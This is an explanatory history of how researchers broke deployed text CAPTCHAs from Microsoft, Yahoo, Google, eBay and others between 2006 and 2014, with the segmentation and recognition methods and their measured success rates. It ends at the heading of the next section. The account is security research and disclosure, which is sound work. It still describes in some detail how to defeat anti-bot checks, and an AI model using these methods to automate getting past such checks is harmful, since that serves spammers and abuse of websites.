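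Chellapilla and colleagues used the phrase "sweet spot" for the range of difficulty that people can manage and programs can't. They warned that it might not exist, and they expected it to shrink as computers improved, because people were unlikely to get better at reading CAPTCHAs.

### Microsoft's arcs

The Microsoft team concluded that designers could no longer rely on recognition for much protection and should make segmentation the hard part. Researchers came to use the term segmentation resistance for a design's ability to stop a program from finding the separate characters. Yan and El Ahmad, in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), credited Microsoft's team with establishing the principle. The principle was still accepted in 2014, when *The End is Nigh*, a paper on automated solvers, described the single-character study as seminal.

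Before Microsoft had most of this evidence, Simard and his colleagues had already built the CAPTCHA for signing up to Hotmail, the company's email service, on the assumption that segmentation is much harder than recognition. *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans* reported that it had significantly reduced the number of registrations per day with little effect on customer support. That is what you would expect if the test stopped bots, but the evidence is indirect, because some people may also have given up without contacting anyone.

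An attacker with a trained recognizer could handle a new font or a new warp by labeling more examples and retraining, but segmentation still needed a programmer to study each scheme and write a new routine. Chellapilla and Simard therefore expected that a designer who relied on segmentation could easily change the fonts, distortions or types of arc and force attackers to do extensive work each time.

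Good recognition also weakens an older defense, longer strings. Chellapilla and colleagues wrote that, without a dictionary, the strength of a CAPTCHA grows exponentially with its length. That is true against blind guessing and against a recognizer that makes many mistakes. But if a solver recognizes 99% of characters, going from eight characters to 16 lowers its chance of reading them all only from 92% to 85%. Longer strings then help only if they also make segmentation harder. They also annoy people, which is why most websites used no more than eight characters.

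Microsoft's way of making segmentation hard was to surround the text with arcs that could pass for parts of letters. Each such arc is a candidate that the solver has to reject, so adding arcs increases the number of possible choices. The deployed scheme that Yan and El Ahmad studied had eight capital letters and digits in dark blue on light gray, with three kinds of arc:

- Thick arcs in the text color, about as wide as a letter's thick strokes, which stood near the characters without crossing them.
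- Thin arcs in the text color, which crossed characters and thick arcs and so could join them into one connected component.
- Thin arcs in the background color, which cut through characters and sometimes split them.

The single-character experiments help to explain this choice. Thick arcs drawn across a character were the only clutter that seriously reduced the network's accuracy, but they reduced people's accuracy more. Thick arcs beside a character affected neither, so a designer could add many of them to make segmentation harder without making the real characters less readable. In the studies with whole images, people still got at least 92% of characters right with 36 such arcs.

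Chellapilla and colleagues also tested two arc-based designs on 38 people, with ten challenges of each design. Participants got more than 91% of characters right on the first and more than 89% on the second, which had far more clutter, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team described this as very high accuracy, but these figures are for single characters. If errors were independent, 91% per character would mean passing only 47% of challenges. The real pass rate was probably higher, but may still have been some way short of the team's target of about 90%.

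Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) later estimated how often people pass whole challenges. For *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, they paid online workers to solve 13 image schemes. The workers' success rate on Microsoft's scheme was about 80%, the third lowest of the 13, and they took 13 seconds on average. By then, they report, Microsoft was squeezing the characters until they touched, so the result reflects the difficulty of a segmentation-based design for people more than the effect of the arcs.

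The evidence that the arcs would stop programs was even weaker. Chellapilla and Simard listed Microsoft's scheme beside the six they attacked but gave no success rate for it. They said their earlier segmentation routines would fail on it, and they had not yet tested the more general solver they had outlined. In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad wrote a simple program that correctly segmented more than 90% of the scheme's challenges.

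## Simple segmentation attacks on deployed CAPTCHAs, 2006 to 2009

Jeff Yan, a lecturer at Newcastle University with a doctorate in computer security, and his doctoral student Ahmad Salah El Ahmad treated a CAPTCHA scheme rather like a cipher, looking for anything that stayed the same from one challenge to the next. Most earlier attacks had come from specialists in machine vision or machine learning, who wanted to find out how well a program could read. Yan and El Ahmad began with a web service that made CAPTCHAs for other sites, and by early 2008 they had also attacked the schemes Microsoft, Yahoo and Google used on their own websites.

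### Counting pixels

Tim Converse set up the web service Captchaservice.org in 2005. One of its CAPTCHA schemes showed a six-letter English word in capitals, and another showed six random letters. The service distorted both by shearing. It slid each column of pixels up or down by an amount that varied randomly but smoothly across the image, then slid each row left or right in the same way, so the letters looked bent and wavy.

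Yan and El Ahmad (2007), in *Breaking Visual CAPTCHAs with Naïve Pattern Recognition Algorithms*, first tried a leading commercial OCR program on 100 of the word images. It read none of them completely.

The shearing didn't change a letter's number of dark pixels, however, because sliding a column of pixels moves them without adding or removing any. Only three pairs of letters had the same count: J and L, K and O, and P and V. A program could therefore identify most letters without analyzing their shapes, by counting their pixels and looking up the number in a table. Simple checks of shape could tell apart the letters in each pair.

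The program still had to separate the letters, and its first method was crude. In the published example, it fails to cut between the S and the K of FRISKY, leaving five pieces of 133, 208, 121, 372 and 153 pixels. Four of these counts match F, R, I and Y in the table, but no letter has 372 pixels, so the result is FRI\*\*Y, with two letters unknown.

Five words in the program's dictionary fit this pattern. To choose among them, the program adds up the pixels in the whole image:

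133 + 208 + 121 + 372 + 153 = 987

The program then adds up the table's counts for the letters of each candidate word, and only FRISKY totals 987. It uses its dictionary as the Berkeley attack on EZ-Gimpy did, but it only has to add counts instead of warping stored letters to fit the image.

Without the dictionary, the method solved 36% of the word challenges. The dictionary and some repairs raised that to 92–94%, and a better way of separating the letters raised it to 99–100%. Yan and El Ahmad point out that many other schemes then in use on the web had similar design errors, and that the same simple attacks broke them too. Captchaservice.org later closed, which they attributed to their work.

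This attack is a counterexample to von Ahn and colleagues' argument that anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would at least solve a useful AI problem. A table of pixel counts for one font doesn't help a program read sheared text in another, so the attack program can't be turned into a better reader. Under the Carnegie Mellon group's formal definition, the schemes were not secure CAPTCHAs, even though commercial OCR software failed on them. The OCR result and the PessimalPrint experiment were both misleading because an attacker doesn't have to use a general-purpose product.

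Varying the thickness of the strokes would have changed the counts and stopped the attack. But the schemes probably would still have been broken, because the letters were easy to separate and Microsoft's experiments had already shown that a neural network could read single letters even when they were badly distorted.

### The regularities in Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's scheme was a more serious design. Its designers included specialists in document processing, machine learning, security and human-computer interaction. The company had kept revising the scheme since 2002 and had filed three patent applications on it. The designers had called it "extremely difficult and expensive for computers to solve", which was fair given the methods known at the time. In *A Projection-based Segmentation Algorithm for Breaking MSN and YAHOO CAPTCHAs*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2008) applied Chellapilla's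 segmentation method to 100 of its challenges and isolated only 41% of the individual characters. The method therefore segmented at most 41% of whole challenges, and probably far fewer.

In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad studied 100 challenges they had collected from Microsoft's website. They had no access to the code that generated the challenges, but they could see that several features hardly varied.

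The colors never changed, so the same brightness cut-off separated the text from the background in every image. The background-colored arcs that cut through characters were thin enough for the program to fill in most of the gaps they left.

The program then found the connected components by filling each one with its own color, like a paint-bucket tool. A component could be a character, an arc, or several of these joined together. Yan and El Ahmad wrote that they were the first to segment a CAPTCHA this way, but Chellapilla and Simard's routines had also looked for connected components, so the novelty was mostly in what the Newcastle program did next.

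The attack had to decide which components were arcs. Microsoft's thick arcs never crossed the characters, so each one usually formed its own component unless a thin arc linked it to a character.

The thick arcs also usually contained fewer pixels than characters and lay closer to the edge of the image. Characters stood side by side, so if one component was above another, one of the two had to be an arc. This check on relative position removed more arcs than any other. No arc enclosed a hole, so the program could safely keep any component that had one, such as A, B, D, P, Q, 4, 6, 8 or 9.

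Every challenge also had exactly eight characters. If more than eight components remained, at least one was an arc, often the first or last. If fewer than eight remained, some contained several characters joined by thin arcs, and the program could often identify those components.

In one of the published examples, blank columns divide the challenge into four chunks. If the order doesn't matter, there are only five ways to spread eight characters over four chunks:

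- 5 + 1 + 1 + 1
- 4 + 2 + 1 + 1
- 3 + 3 + 1 + 1
- 3 + 2 + 2 + 1
- 2 + 2 + 2 + 2

Three of the chunks are wide enough to hold more than one character, which rules out the first three possibilities. One of these wide chunks contains three separate components, which rules out the last possibility. That chunk must therefore hold three characters, and the other two wide chunks must hold two each. The program then cuts any joined characters into pieces of equal width, a crude method that usually works.

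None of these steps required the program to know what any character was.

The program correctly segmented 91 of the 100 challenges that Yan and El Ahmad had studied. They then tested it on 500 new ones and checked the results by hand. It segmented 92% of the new challenges, taking about 80 milliseconds each on an ordinary desktop computer, though they noted that the new set happened to be slightly easier. The 92% rate was higher than Chellapilla and Simard had managed on five of the six schemes they attacked.

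Huang and colleagues also built their own method for Microsoft's scheme. It removed clutter by finding regions whose columns contained few dark pixels, and it isolated 55% of the characters, up from 41%. The Newcastle figure is higher even though it counts whole challenges rather than characters. Even if all of the Huang method's errors had fallen in the same challenges, it could have fully segmented only 55% of them. Both methods used the fixed length of eight characters, but the Newcastle program also used the positions of the arcs, which probably explains much of the difference.

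In an early draft of their study, Yan and El Ahmad explain why the program failed on 40 of the 500 new challenges. In 17 it missed an arc, and in 16 it misjudged which component contained joined characters, for example because a single W was wider than two narrower characters together. In the other seven it made the equal cuts in the wrong place. Finding more of the arcs would also have reduced the misjudgments, because mistaking an arc for a character throws off the program's count of the eight characters.

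### From 92% segmented to 61% solved

News reports said that the attack solved about 60% of Microsoft's CAPTCHAs. This figure is an estimate, because the program only separated the characters. Yan and El Ahmad took a recognition rate of 95% per character from Microsoft's own experiments and applied the usual formula:

0.92 × 0.95⁸ = 0.61

They considered 95% a conservative estimate. The characters in the deployed scheme were much less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiments, and they found no visible damage to the characters their program separated. They could also trim off some remnants of the thin arcs. However, Microsoft had trained its network on tens of thousands of clean single characters, and nobody had tested it on pieces cut out of real challenges.

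The attack's estimated success rate would be 40% if the recognizer read 90% of the characters correctly, and 85% if it read 99%. But the scheme would fail even with a much less accurate recognizer. The recognizer would have to misread more than 43% of the characters to keep the attack's success rate below the 1% standard, and about 68% to keep it below Microsoft's own limit of 0.01%. Chellapilla and Simard's network had never misread more than 18% on any of the six commercial schemes.

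The attack depended on good character recognition, but Microsoft had designed the scheme assuming that attackers could already read single characters. The new element in 2007 was a way to locate those characters, which came from studying the scheme's design.

### False arcs, connecting lines and crowding

Yan and El Ahmad classified the three big companies' designs by how they resisted segmentation. Microsoft scattered random arcs that could pass for characters, Yahoo joined characters with lines at random angles, and Google crowded characters together until many touched.

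Yahoo used the scheme they attacked until March 2008. Their attack was a variant of the Microsoft one that also looked for rows and columns with few dark pixels, which usually contained only a piece of a line. It segmented about 77% of challenges, for an estimated success rate of about 60%. This estimate is better supported than the one for Microsoft because Chellapilla and Simard had measured a recognition rate of 95.2% on Yahoo's 2004 scheme, which was apparently the same design or a close relative. Since the recognition rates are almost equal, the improvement over Chellapilla and Simard's 46% success rate comes entirely from better segmentation. A Russian group had also claimed to solve about 35% of the challenges in this scheme but did not publish its method.

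Google's scheme resisted the attack much better. Only the paint-bucket step worked on it, and only when there was a gap between every pair of neighboring letters. That step segmented 12 of 100 challenges, for an estimated success rate of 8.7%. The estimate is probably a little high, because Chellapilla and Simard's network had recognized only 89% of Google's characters, a rate that would lower it to about 6%.

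Chellapilla and Simard had segmented 10.2% of Google's challenges in 2004. The 12% figure comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%, and the difference from 10.2% could be due to chance. There is therefore no sign that attackers got better at defeating crowding in those years, although they got much better at defeating lines and arcs.

A likely reason is that arcs and lines are extra objects, which a program can delete if it can detect how they differ from characters. Crowding adds no extra objects, so the program has to find where one letter stops and the next begins.

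Yahoo adopted crowding in March 2008. The characters in its new scheme usually touched or had lines running between them, and their number varied, so attackers could no longer rely on a known character count as they had against Microsoft's scheme. Yan and El Ahmad found serious flaws within a week. They could estimate the number of characters correctly from the width of the text more than 68% of the time. Some challenges were slanted, but almost always at the same angle, so a program could make its cuts at that angle. Two simple methods, with rules for choosing between them, segmented a third of the challenges.

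| Scheme | Main defense | Challenges segmented | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, summer 2007 | False arcs | 92% | 61% |
| Yahoo, until March 2008 | Connecting lines | 77% | 60% |
| Google, winter of 2007 to 2008 | Crowding | 12% | 8.7% |
| Yahoo, from March 2008 | Crowding and connecting lines | 33% | 26% |

All four schemes fail both the 0.01% and the 1% standards. But crowding helped Yahoo even though the company did it badly, since the estimated success rate of attacks fell by more than half between its two schemes.

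Crowding also makes a CAPTCHA harder for people. When letters touch, "cl" can look like "d", "rn" like "m" and "vv" like "w". In 2007 Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6% of Google's challenges. They found confusing characters in about 10% of challenges in Yahoo's new scheme, but had rarely seen them in its predecessor. Microsoft's researchers wanted people to pass about 90% of the time. By that standard, ambiguous letters alone could cause all the human errors that Yahoo's scheme could allow. Yan and El Ahmad suggested that Yahoo could drop the connecting lines, which they thought would make the scheme easier for people but no less secure.

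### Disclosure and the spammers

Yan and El Ahmad told Microsoft about the weakness in its CAPTCHA in September 2007. At the company's request, they kept their paper confidential until April 10, 2008, and they did not release their program. Microsoft offered to list them on a new website for people who reported security flaws in its online services. Yan and El Ahmad also warned Yahoo and gave it time to respond. Yahoo stopped using its older scheme, and Google appeared to have fixed its weakness by the time the final paper went to press.

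While the paper was still confidential, spammers were already getting past Microsoft's test. In February 2008 the security company Websense analyzed a bot that signed up for Windows Live accounts. The bot sent each image to a remote server, which returned the right answer 30% to 35% of the time. Outsiders did not know whether the server ran a program or passed the images to low-paid workers.

In *Scientists help Microsoft and Yahoo improve online security* (2008), a Newcastle University press release, Yan said the research had shown that "computers, not people" could break the code much more easily than anyone had thought. The research did show that a program could break the code easily, but not that the spammers had used one.

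Microsoft changed its scheme in the fall of 2008, and the following February Websense reported that spammers had broken the new version as well. Computerworld reported that they succeeded 12.5% to 20% of the time, down from as much as 35%, and that the server took 20 to 25 seconds to answer, up from as little as six. These figures do not settle whether a program or people solved the challenges. The low success rate suggests a program, because the paid workers whom Bursztein and colleagues later tested solved about 80% of Microsoft's challenges, but the delay suggests people, because the Newcastle program segmented a challenge in less than a tenth of a second.

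The revision roughly halved the spammers' success rate, but 12.5% is still more than a thousand times Microsoft's limit. Prince (2009), in *Microsoft's CAPTCHA Takes Another Blow as Hackers Look to Abuse Hotmail*, reported that company officials said the improvements they were making included overlapping characters, new distortions and live monitoring of attacks.

Times Higher Education's *Hack attack* (2008) credited Yan's work with a recent reduction in junk email, but this is hard to confirm. According to figures from the security firm MessageLabs, quoted by Prince, the share of spam sent from webmail accounts peaked at 25% in September 2008, about five months after the Newcastle paper came out, and averaged about 12% for the rest of the year. Any fall after September may have had other causes.

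### A sound principle, badly carried out

Yan and El Ahmad thought segmentation resistance was a sound principle that the companies had implemented badly. They blamed a lack of security expertise. The designers had tested their schemes against known methods of reading text but had not considered what else an attacker might exploit.

This criticism applies to Captchaservice.org, where a designer who counted the pixels in a few images would have seen the problem. It also applies to the constant slant in Yahoo's new scheme, which Yahoo could easily have removed by varying the angle at random.

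It is less fair to Microsoft, because some of the regularities in its scheme were there to help people. The thick arcs stayed clear of the characters so that the characters stayed readable. The fixed length helped because an arc at the start of a challenge could look like a J, a 7 or an L, and a visitor who knew that there were always eight characters could count the others and ignore it. Yan and El Ahmad wrote that an unpredictable length would make an attack like theirs much harder or even impossible, but that people might then be unable to tell the arcs from the characters.

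Some regularities were careless and could be removed with no downside, but the designers could not simply randomize everything, because other regularities made the test usable. Removing those would lower the pass rate for people as well as for programs. The 2008 papers do not measure how many people would fail a version of Microsoft's scheme without those regularities, so they do not show whether a good version was possible.

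Yan and El Ahmad suggested that Microsoft let characters touch, place arcs and characters next to each other in any direction, and vary the widths of the characters. They said Google could "entirely defeat" their attack just by closing the remaining gaps between its letters. In *Researchers*, an April 2008 ABC News report, Yan said that Google seemed to have the most effective CAPTCHAs of the three companies because programs had difficulty separating the characters.

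They also doubted that anyone would find a single segmentation attack that worked on all text CAPTCHAs, because there were hundreds of design variations. They expected instead to assemble a toolbox of methods that companies could use to test their schemes before releasing them. In their own work, they had needed a variant of the Microsoft attack for Yahoo's old scheme and new methods for its replacement.

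They trusted crowding most as a defense, though they said there was no conclusive evidence for it yet. Later evidence was mixed. According to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011), only Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, which Google had acquired, consistently resisted a Stanford solver. But in the same year, *The Robustness of Google CAPTCHAs* (El Ahmad, Yan and Tayara, 2011) reported a new attack that worked on both.

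## Fifteen website CAPTCHAs against one solver, 2010 to 2012

By 2011 Elie Bursztein, Matthieu Martin and John Mitchell at Stanford University had built Decaptcha, the kind of toolbox that Yan and El Ahmad expected. It lets an attacker swap one image-processing method for another without changing the rest of the program. Most earlier studies had attacked a few schemes with routines written for those schemes, so it was hard to tell a strong defense from one that had received less attention. Bursztein and colleagues ran Decaptcha on 15 schemes and tested it the same way each time.

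The researchers chose popular websites that showed a CAPTCHA at registration, along with services that supplied CAPTCHAs to other sites. These included eBay, Wikipedia, Google, the Chinese search engine Baidu and Blizzard, the company behind World of Warcraft. For each scheme, they collected 11,000 challenges and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to type the answers. They trained Decaptcha on 500 labeled challenges and tested it on 1,000 others that they had not used in training or development.

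Decaptcha was scored against the workers' answers, and workers often disagree. In their 2010 study of human solvers, Bursztein and colleagues showed each image to three workers, and all three typed the same answer only 71% of the time. Where the workers' answer was wrong, a correct reading by Decaptcha would have counted as an error, so its scores may be slightly too low.

### Five stages

Earlier solvers cleaned the image, segmented it and recognized the characters. Decaptcha adds a step after segmentation and another after recognition.

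Pre-processing removes the background and reduces the image to black and white. Discarding the shades of gray had made OCR systems less accurate in the 1995 tests, but the Stanford group found that it never caused a problem here. Segmentation then separates the characters, by default with the Newcastle group's paint-bucket filling, which works on tilted letters as long as they don't touch.

Post-segmentation cleans the pieces one at a time and always scales them to the same size, so that a large "a" and a small one look alike to the recognizer. The recognizer trains on pieces that have already been through these stages, so it learns to identify letters with the same kind of damage from cleaning that they will have in the test.

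Post-processing corrects the answer using whatever the attacker knows about possible answers. Slashdot used single English words, so Decaptcha could run a spell-checker on its reading. The group also loosened the segmentation to accept badly cut letters that it would otherwise have rejected, relying on the spell-checker to repair them. Together, these changes raised Decaptcha's score on Slashdot from 24% to 35%.

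### Results by type of defense

The table groups the schemes by the defense Bursztein and colleagues assigned to each. The last column gives the 2010 study's estimates of human accuracy for the ten schemes that appear in both studies.

| Defense | Scheme | Coverage | Precision | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Captcha.net | 96% | 73% | 84% |
| Background | NIH | 87% | 72% | – |
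| Background | Blizzard | 75% | 70% | 95% |
| Background | Authorize | 84% | 66% | 98% |
| Background | Reddit | 71% | 42% | – |
| Background | Skyrock | 30% | 2% | 95% |
| Lines | Slashdot | 52% | 35% | 87% |
| Lines | Digg | 86% | 20% | 92% |
| Lines | CNN | 50% | 16% | – |
| Crowding | Megaupload | not given | 93% | – |
| Crowding | eBay | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| Crowding | Baidu | 98% | 5% | 93% |
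| Crowding | Google | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Crowding | reCAPTCHA | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Not classified | Wikipedia | 57% | 25% | – |

Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 schemes by the group's standard of 1% precision. Precision normally means the share of attempted challenges that a solver gets right, but the paper defines it as "the fraction of captchas answered correctly," which could also mean the share of all challenges. On the normal meaning, Decaptcha attempted 57% of the Wikipedia challenges and solved 25% of those, or about 14% of the total. The paper probably means the share of all challenges, because its introduction puts the success rate on Wikipedia at about 25%, and precision never exceeds coverage (the share of challenges attempted) in its table. That pattern must hold if both figures are shares of all challenges, and would otherwise be a coincidence. The choice of meaning matters only for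 Skyrock, where the normal one would leave Decaptcha solving 0.6% of all challenges, too few to count as a break if the 1% standard applied to all challenges.

The group needed no new algorithm to break seven of the 13 schemes, and the last three it tried, CNN, Megaupload and Reddit, took less than three hours altogether. With a toolbox of algorithms in place, many designs no longer took extensive work to break, although Chellapilla and Simard had expected each change of design to require it.

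**Backgrounds.** Blizzard placed its letters on random screenshots from its games, so that an attacker could not learn the background. But the letters had to stand out to visitors, and they came in a limited number of bright colors. Decaptcha tried the possible text colors one at a time, keeping only the pixels close to that color and checking whether they looked like a row of letters. Captcha.net covered its image with black specks in the same color as the text. Pixels in a speck have fewer dark neighbors than pixels inside a letter, so a filter that looks at each pixel's surroundings removed the specks and left the letters. Authorize.net, a payment service, combined gray specks with text and background of similar colors. Bursztein and colleagues thought the combination made the scheme weaker, because it gave the attacker two ways to attack it.

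Skyrock, a social network popular in French-speaking countries, did much better. It used pairs of colors that people can easily tell apart but whose red, green and blue values are nearly the same. Decaptcha made some progress by comparing hues instead, which is closer to how people see color. El Ahmad, Yan and Ng (2012) argued in *CAPTCHA Design* that the choice of colors, which designers usually make for ease of use, also has critical implications for security.

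The Stanford group advised designers to use backgrounds only for decoration, since attackers could probably remove any of them with enough effort. Skyrock is weak evidence for this prediction, because its challenges were among the easiest for people and, of the 13 broken schemes, the hardest for the solver.

Digg, a link-sharing site, drew lines through its text that were thinner than the strokes of the letters, so the method for removing specks also removed the lines. Slashdot's lines were as thick as the letters and survived that kind of filter, but they were easy to find because they ran across the whole image.

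A line-finding program starts from the outlines that edge detection produces. It counts each edge pixel as a vote for every straight line that could pass through it, so longer lines collect more votes. In a hypothetical image 200 pixels wide, with letters 30 pixels tall, a line from one side to the other would collect roughly 200 votes and the upright of a letter about 30. The program can then use the vote totals to tell lines from letters, without having to recognize the letters.

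Finding the lines was easier than removing them cleanly, because deleting a line also deletes part of any letter it crosses. Slashdot drew some of its letters as hollow outlines, and removing the lines often destroyed them. The group gave this as the main reason for the low score.

**Crowding.** eBay's challenges each had six digits, which touched because the site tilted and shifted them. Decaptcha could not detect the boundaries between touching digits, but it could estimate them because the number of digits was fixed and their widths were similar. For example, if paint-bucket filling found one blob four times as wide as another, the wide one probably held four digits, so the program cut it into four equal parts. Bursztein and colleagues called this opportunistic segmentation. The Newcastle attack on Microsoft's scheme had exploited the same weakness.

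Baidu also used a fixed length of four characters, but tilted them heavily and drew a wavy line across them. Decaptcha answered 98% of these challenges and was right on 5%. It could nearly always cut the image into four pieces, but it usually cut in the wrong places and could not detect these errors.

Google's challenges had far fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. They were pronounceable nonsense words of four to ten lower-case letters, squeezed together along a wavy line. A block of joined letters might contain five wide letters or eight narrow ones, so cutting it into equal parts would rarely separate the letters.

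The solver's success rate on the five crowded schemes ranged from 93% to 0%, the widest spread of any group. Bursztein and colleagues concluded that lines and crowding were safer than backgrounds, but the type of defense predicts the solver's success much less well than whether the designer also hid the number and width of the characters. The schemes were tested as the websites had made them, and they differed in fonts, lengths and distortions as well as in the listed defense.

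### The Megaupload schemes

Decaptcha's best result, 93%, was on a crowded scheme from the file-storage site Megaupload. El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall (2010), in *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*, had already attacked a Megaupload scheme that the site had recently stopped using. Their program segmented 78% of its challenges, taking about 120 milliseconds for each on an ordinary desktop computer.

That scheme resisted segmentation in a way they had not seen before. The paper's keywords include Gestalt perception, people's tendency to see a whole shape in separate parts. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas*, later described the attack as identifying pieces of characters and merging them. The design therefore seems to have relied on visitors to complete broken letters mentally, but a fairly simple program could also reassemble the pieces.

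The 78% can't be compared directly with Decaptcha's 93%. The 78% is the share of challenges that the program cut up correctly, before any recognition, while the 93% is the share it answered completely. The two groups also may not have attacked the same version. The earlier result still contradicts the Stanford group's belief that nobody had reported breaking any of the 15 schemes. The Stanford group also overlooked the Newcastle attack on Yahoo's crowded scheme in 2008 when it claimed the first successful attacks on crowded characters.

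### What the two zeros meant

Decaptcha scored 0% on both coverage and precision against Google and reCAPTCHA. The group had no working attack on either, and Decaptcha attempted none of their challenges, so the 0% precision does not measure how often an attack would fail.

Bursztein and colleagues wrote that the only option against unpredictable crowding was to recognize the letters without segmenting them first. They suggested a type of neural network that other researchers had designed in the early 1990s to read strings of digits, but did not report testing it. They also wrote that Google's scheme remained unbroken after more than four years in use. This can't be quite right, since Yan and El Ahmad had broken a version of it less than four years earlier, before Google closed the gaps between some of the letters.

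The zeros probably mattered to websites. The Register noted that Digg had moved to reCAPTCHA since the tests.

Others were already making progress on reCAPTCHA, which showed two words from scanned books, at least one of which OCR programs had failed to read. The system had the answer to only one word and graded visitors on that one. In *Breaking reCAPTCHA*, Baecher, Büscher and colleagues avoided segmentation by matching whole words, as the Berkeley group had done with Gimpy. They rendered about 22,000 common English words as images, stored shape contexts for each, and looked for the stored word closest to the challenge. On three successive versions of reCAPTCHA, the last in use in November 2010, their program got the graded word right 12.7%, 5.9% and 11.6% of the time. When the word was on their list, the rates were about 22%, 10% and 24%.

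Other solvers broke reCAPTCHA, by the Stanford standard, at about the time Decaptcha failed on it, and one-step solvers did far better in 2013 and 2014. Like EZ-Gimpy, reCAPTCHA used real words, which helped both visitors and attackers.

### Why the choice of recognizer hardly mattered

Decaptcha used two simple recognizers. One, k-nearest neighbors, stores labeled examples and gives a new piece the label of the examples it most resembles, often just the closest one. The other, a support vector machine, uses the examples to learn boundaries between characters in advance. Bursztein and colleagues chose them because they were quick and needed little adjustment. K-nearest neighbors took 20 seconds to learn from 500 challenges, so the group could quickly see the effect of changing an earlier stage.

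To compare nearest neighbors with the support vector machine, the group generated its own challenges, each with a single defense against recognition, such as rotated letters or mixed fonts. With a mix of five fonts, nearest neighbors got 62% and the support vector machine 59%. The biggest gap was on warped text, where the support vector machine got 61% and nearest neighbors 50%. On the real schemes, the two gave very similar results.

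The formula s × rⁿ explains why. Good recognizers of the time correctly read 97% to 99.5% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. If a solver segments 40% of six-character challenges, it solves 33% of them with the weaker recognizer (0.4 × 0.97⁶) and 39% with the stronger one (0.4 × 0.995⁶), both far above 1%.

In one trial on Blizzard's scheme, Decaptcha solved 66% of the challenges and lost 11% in pre-processing, 18% in segmentation and 5% in recognition. The recognizer therefore read every letter correctly in 66 of every 71 challenges that reached it. Since each challenge had six to eight letters, it must have read about 99% of letters correctly. A perfect recognizer would have raised the success rate only from 66% to 71%, while perfect pre-processing and segmentation would have raised it to about 93%.

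This applies to recognizers trained on the scheme's own letters. Both recognizers failed when the group trained them on upright characters and tested them on rotated ones. An attacker needed a good recognizer, but in 2011 good ones were easy to get and quick to train.

Later results on two of the same schemes also suggest that segmentation limited solvers' success. Makris and Town (2014), in *Character Segmentation for Automatic CAPTCHA Solving*, solved 44% of Slashdot's challenges without a dictionary, against Decaptcha's 24%. They solved 72% of Wikipedia's, against Decaptcha's 25%, on a version they thought differed little from the one Decaptcha had attacked. Like Decaptcha, they used support vector machines, and they put most of their effort into segmentation. Decaptcha's scores are therefore minimum estimates of how breakable the schemes were, as Chellapilla and Simard's had been. Bursztein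 and colleagues had accepted this because they preferred methods that worked on many schemes to a few extra points on one.

### The design advice and its price for people

The Stanford group mainly advised designers to make crowding or lines the chief defense and to remove anything that would help an attacker guess where to cut the text into characters. It suggested varying the number and size of the characters and setting the text along a wave. Lines should look like parts of letters, with the same color, thickness and slope, and should cross only some of the characters. The group also recommended keeping a second scheme ready in case someone broke the first.

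The paper advised against relying on distortion. Distortion confused the recognizers more than any other defense did, but they still solved at least half of the challenges, and it made the test considerably harder for people.

A large character set was also a poor trade-off, because it lowered people's accuracy more than the solver's. Going from digits to a mix of digits, capitals and small letters reduced the solver's accuracy from 100% to 92% and people's from 98% to 82%. An attacker also needed about 40 labeled challenges instead of ten.

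Some of the same researchers later measured how much harder each defense made CAPTCHAs for people to solve. In *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues (2014) had about 27,000 Mechanical Turk workers solve nearly a million generated challenges. The researchers started with six plain black characters on a white background and added one feature at a time.

| Feature | Effect on people's accuracy |
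|---|---|
| One more character | About 1.5 points lower, and one second slower |
| Moderate differences in character size | Almost none |
| Tilting characters by up to about 30 degrees | Almost none |
| Letters that touch | Almost none |
| Letters that overlap | A dramatic fall |
| Up to three thin straight lines | Almost none |
| Each further thin line | About 6 points lower |
| Thick lines | A rapid fall |
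| Wavy lines | Always lower |

Much of the 2011 advice can be followed without making CAPTCHAs much harder for people. Varying the length, size and tilt, for example, removes the clues that Decaptcha used on eBay. Strong crowding, however, makes the text much harder for people to read. In 2011 the group thought people could tolerate a small overlap between letters before their accuracy dropped sharply, but the larger study found a sharp drop with any overlap at all. A designer can therefore let letters touch but has little room to go further.

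The advice on lines is harder to apply. People can ignore thin lines, but Decaptcha could remove them. The thick lines that the group recommended quickly make a challenge unreadable.

In 2010 estimates of human accuracy, the two schemes that Decaptcha could not attempt, Google (86%) and reCAPTCHA (75%), were among the harder ones for people. But schemes that were harder for people were not always harder for Decaptcha. With Captcha.net's specks, people solved 84% and Decaptcha solved 73%. Baidu's CAPTCHAs were easier for people, at 93%, but much harder for Decaptcha.

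These estimates are probably slightly low. The researchers did not know the true answers, so they inferred accuracy from how often three workers agreed. This method gave 93% for eBay, but eBay's own records for 14 million challenges showed 98.5%, perhaps because visitors could ask for a new image when one looked too hard. For reCAPTCHA, the workers had to agree on both words, although the site checked only one.

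Google applied the advice in a new scheme, fully deployed in September 2013. It used six to eight crowded digits of varying size, tilted and set along a wave, with a backup version that added a line. People had solved digit-only CAPTCHAs with 98% accuracy, so the designers expected a similar figure. Accuracy in their first test was 89%, because a crowded, wavy 1 looked like a 7. A font with a bar through the 7 raised it to 97%. Trials on real visitors then showed that people also confused 0 and 8, though less often, and the designers dropped 0, 1 and 7.

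Bursztein and colleagues could not have predicted this from the separate measurements. In about a fifth of the feature pairs they tested, the combined effect on accuracy was not a simple linear function of the two individual effects, and the exceptions followed no pattern. They concluded that designers have to test each combination on people.

People passed the finished scheme 95.3% of the time, 6.7 percentage points more than its predecessor, and asked for a replacement image 55% less often. Using only seven different digits did not make blind guessing practical. If the three possible answer lengths were equally common, someone who always guessed six random digits would succeed about once in 350,000 tries.

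It is less clear how well the scheme stopped programs. Google saw no significant change in abuse, but it also had other ways of spotting bots, and it intended the easier test for cases where the risk was already low. The designers did not claim that the scheme would stop a sophisticated attacker. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the 2011 study's web page that its attacks and design guidelines are obsolete, because researchers have since found general techniques for breaking text CAPTCHAs.

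## Segmentation and recognition in one step, 2013 to 2014

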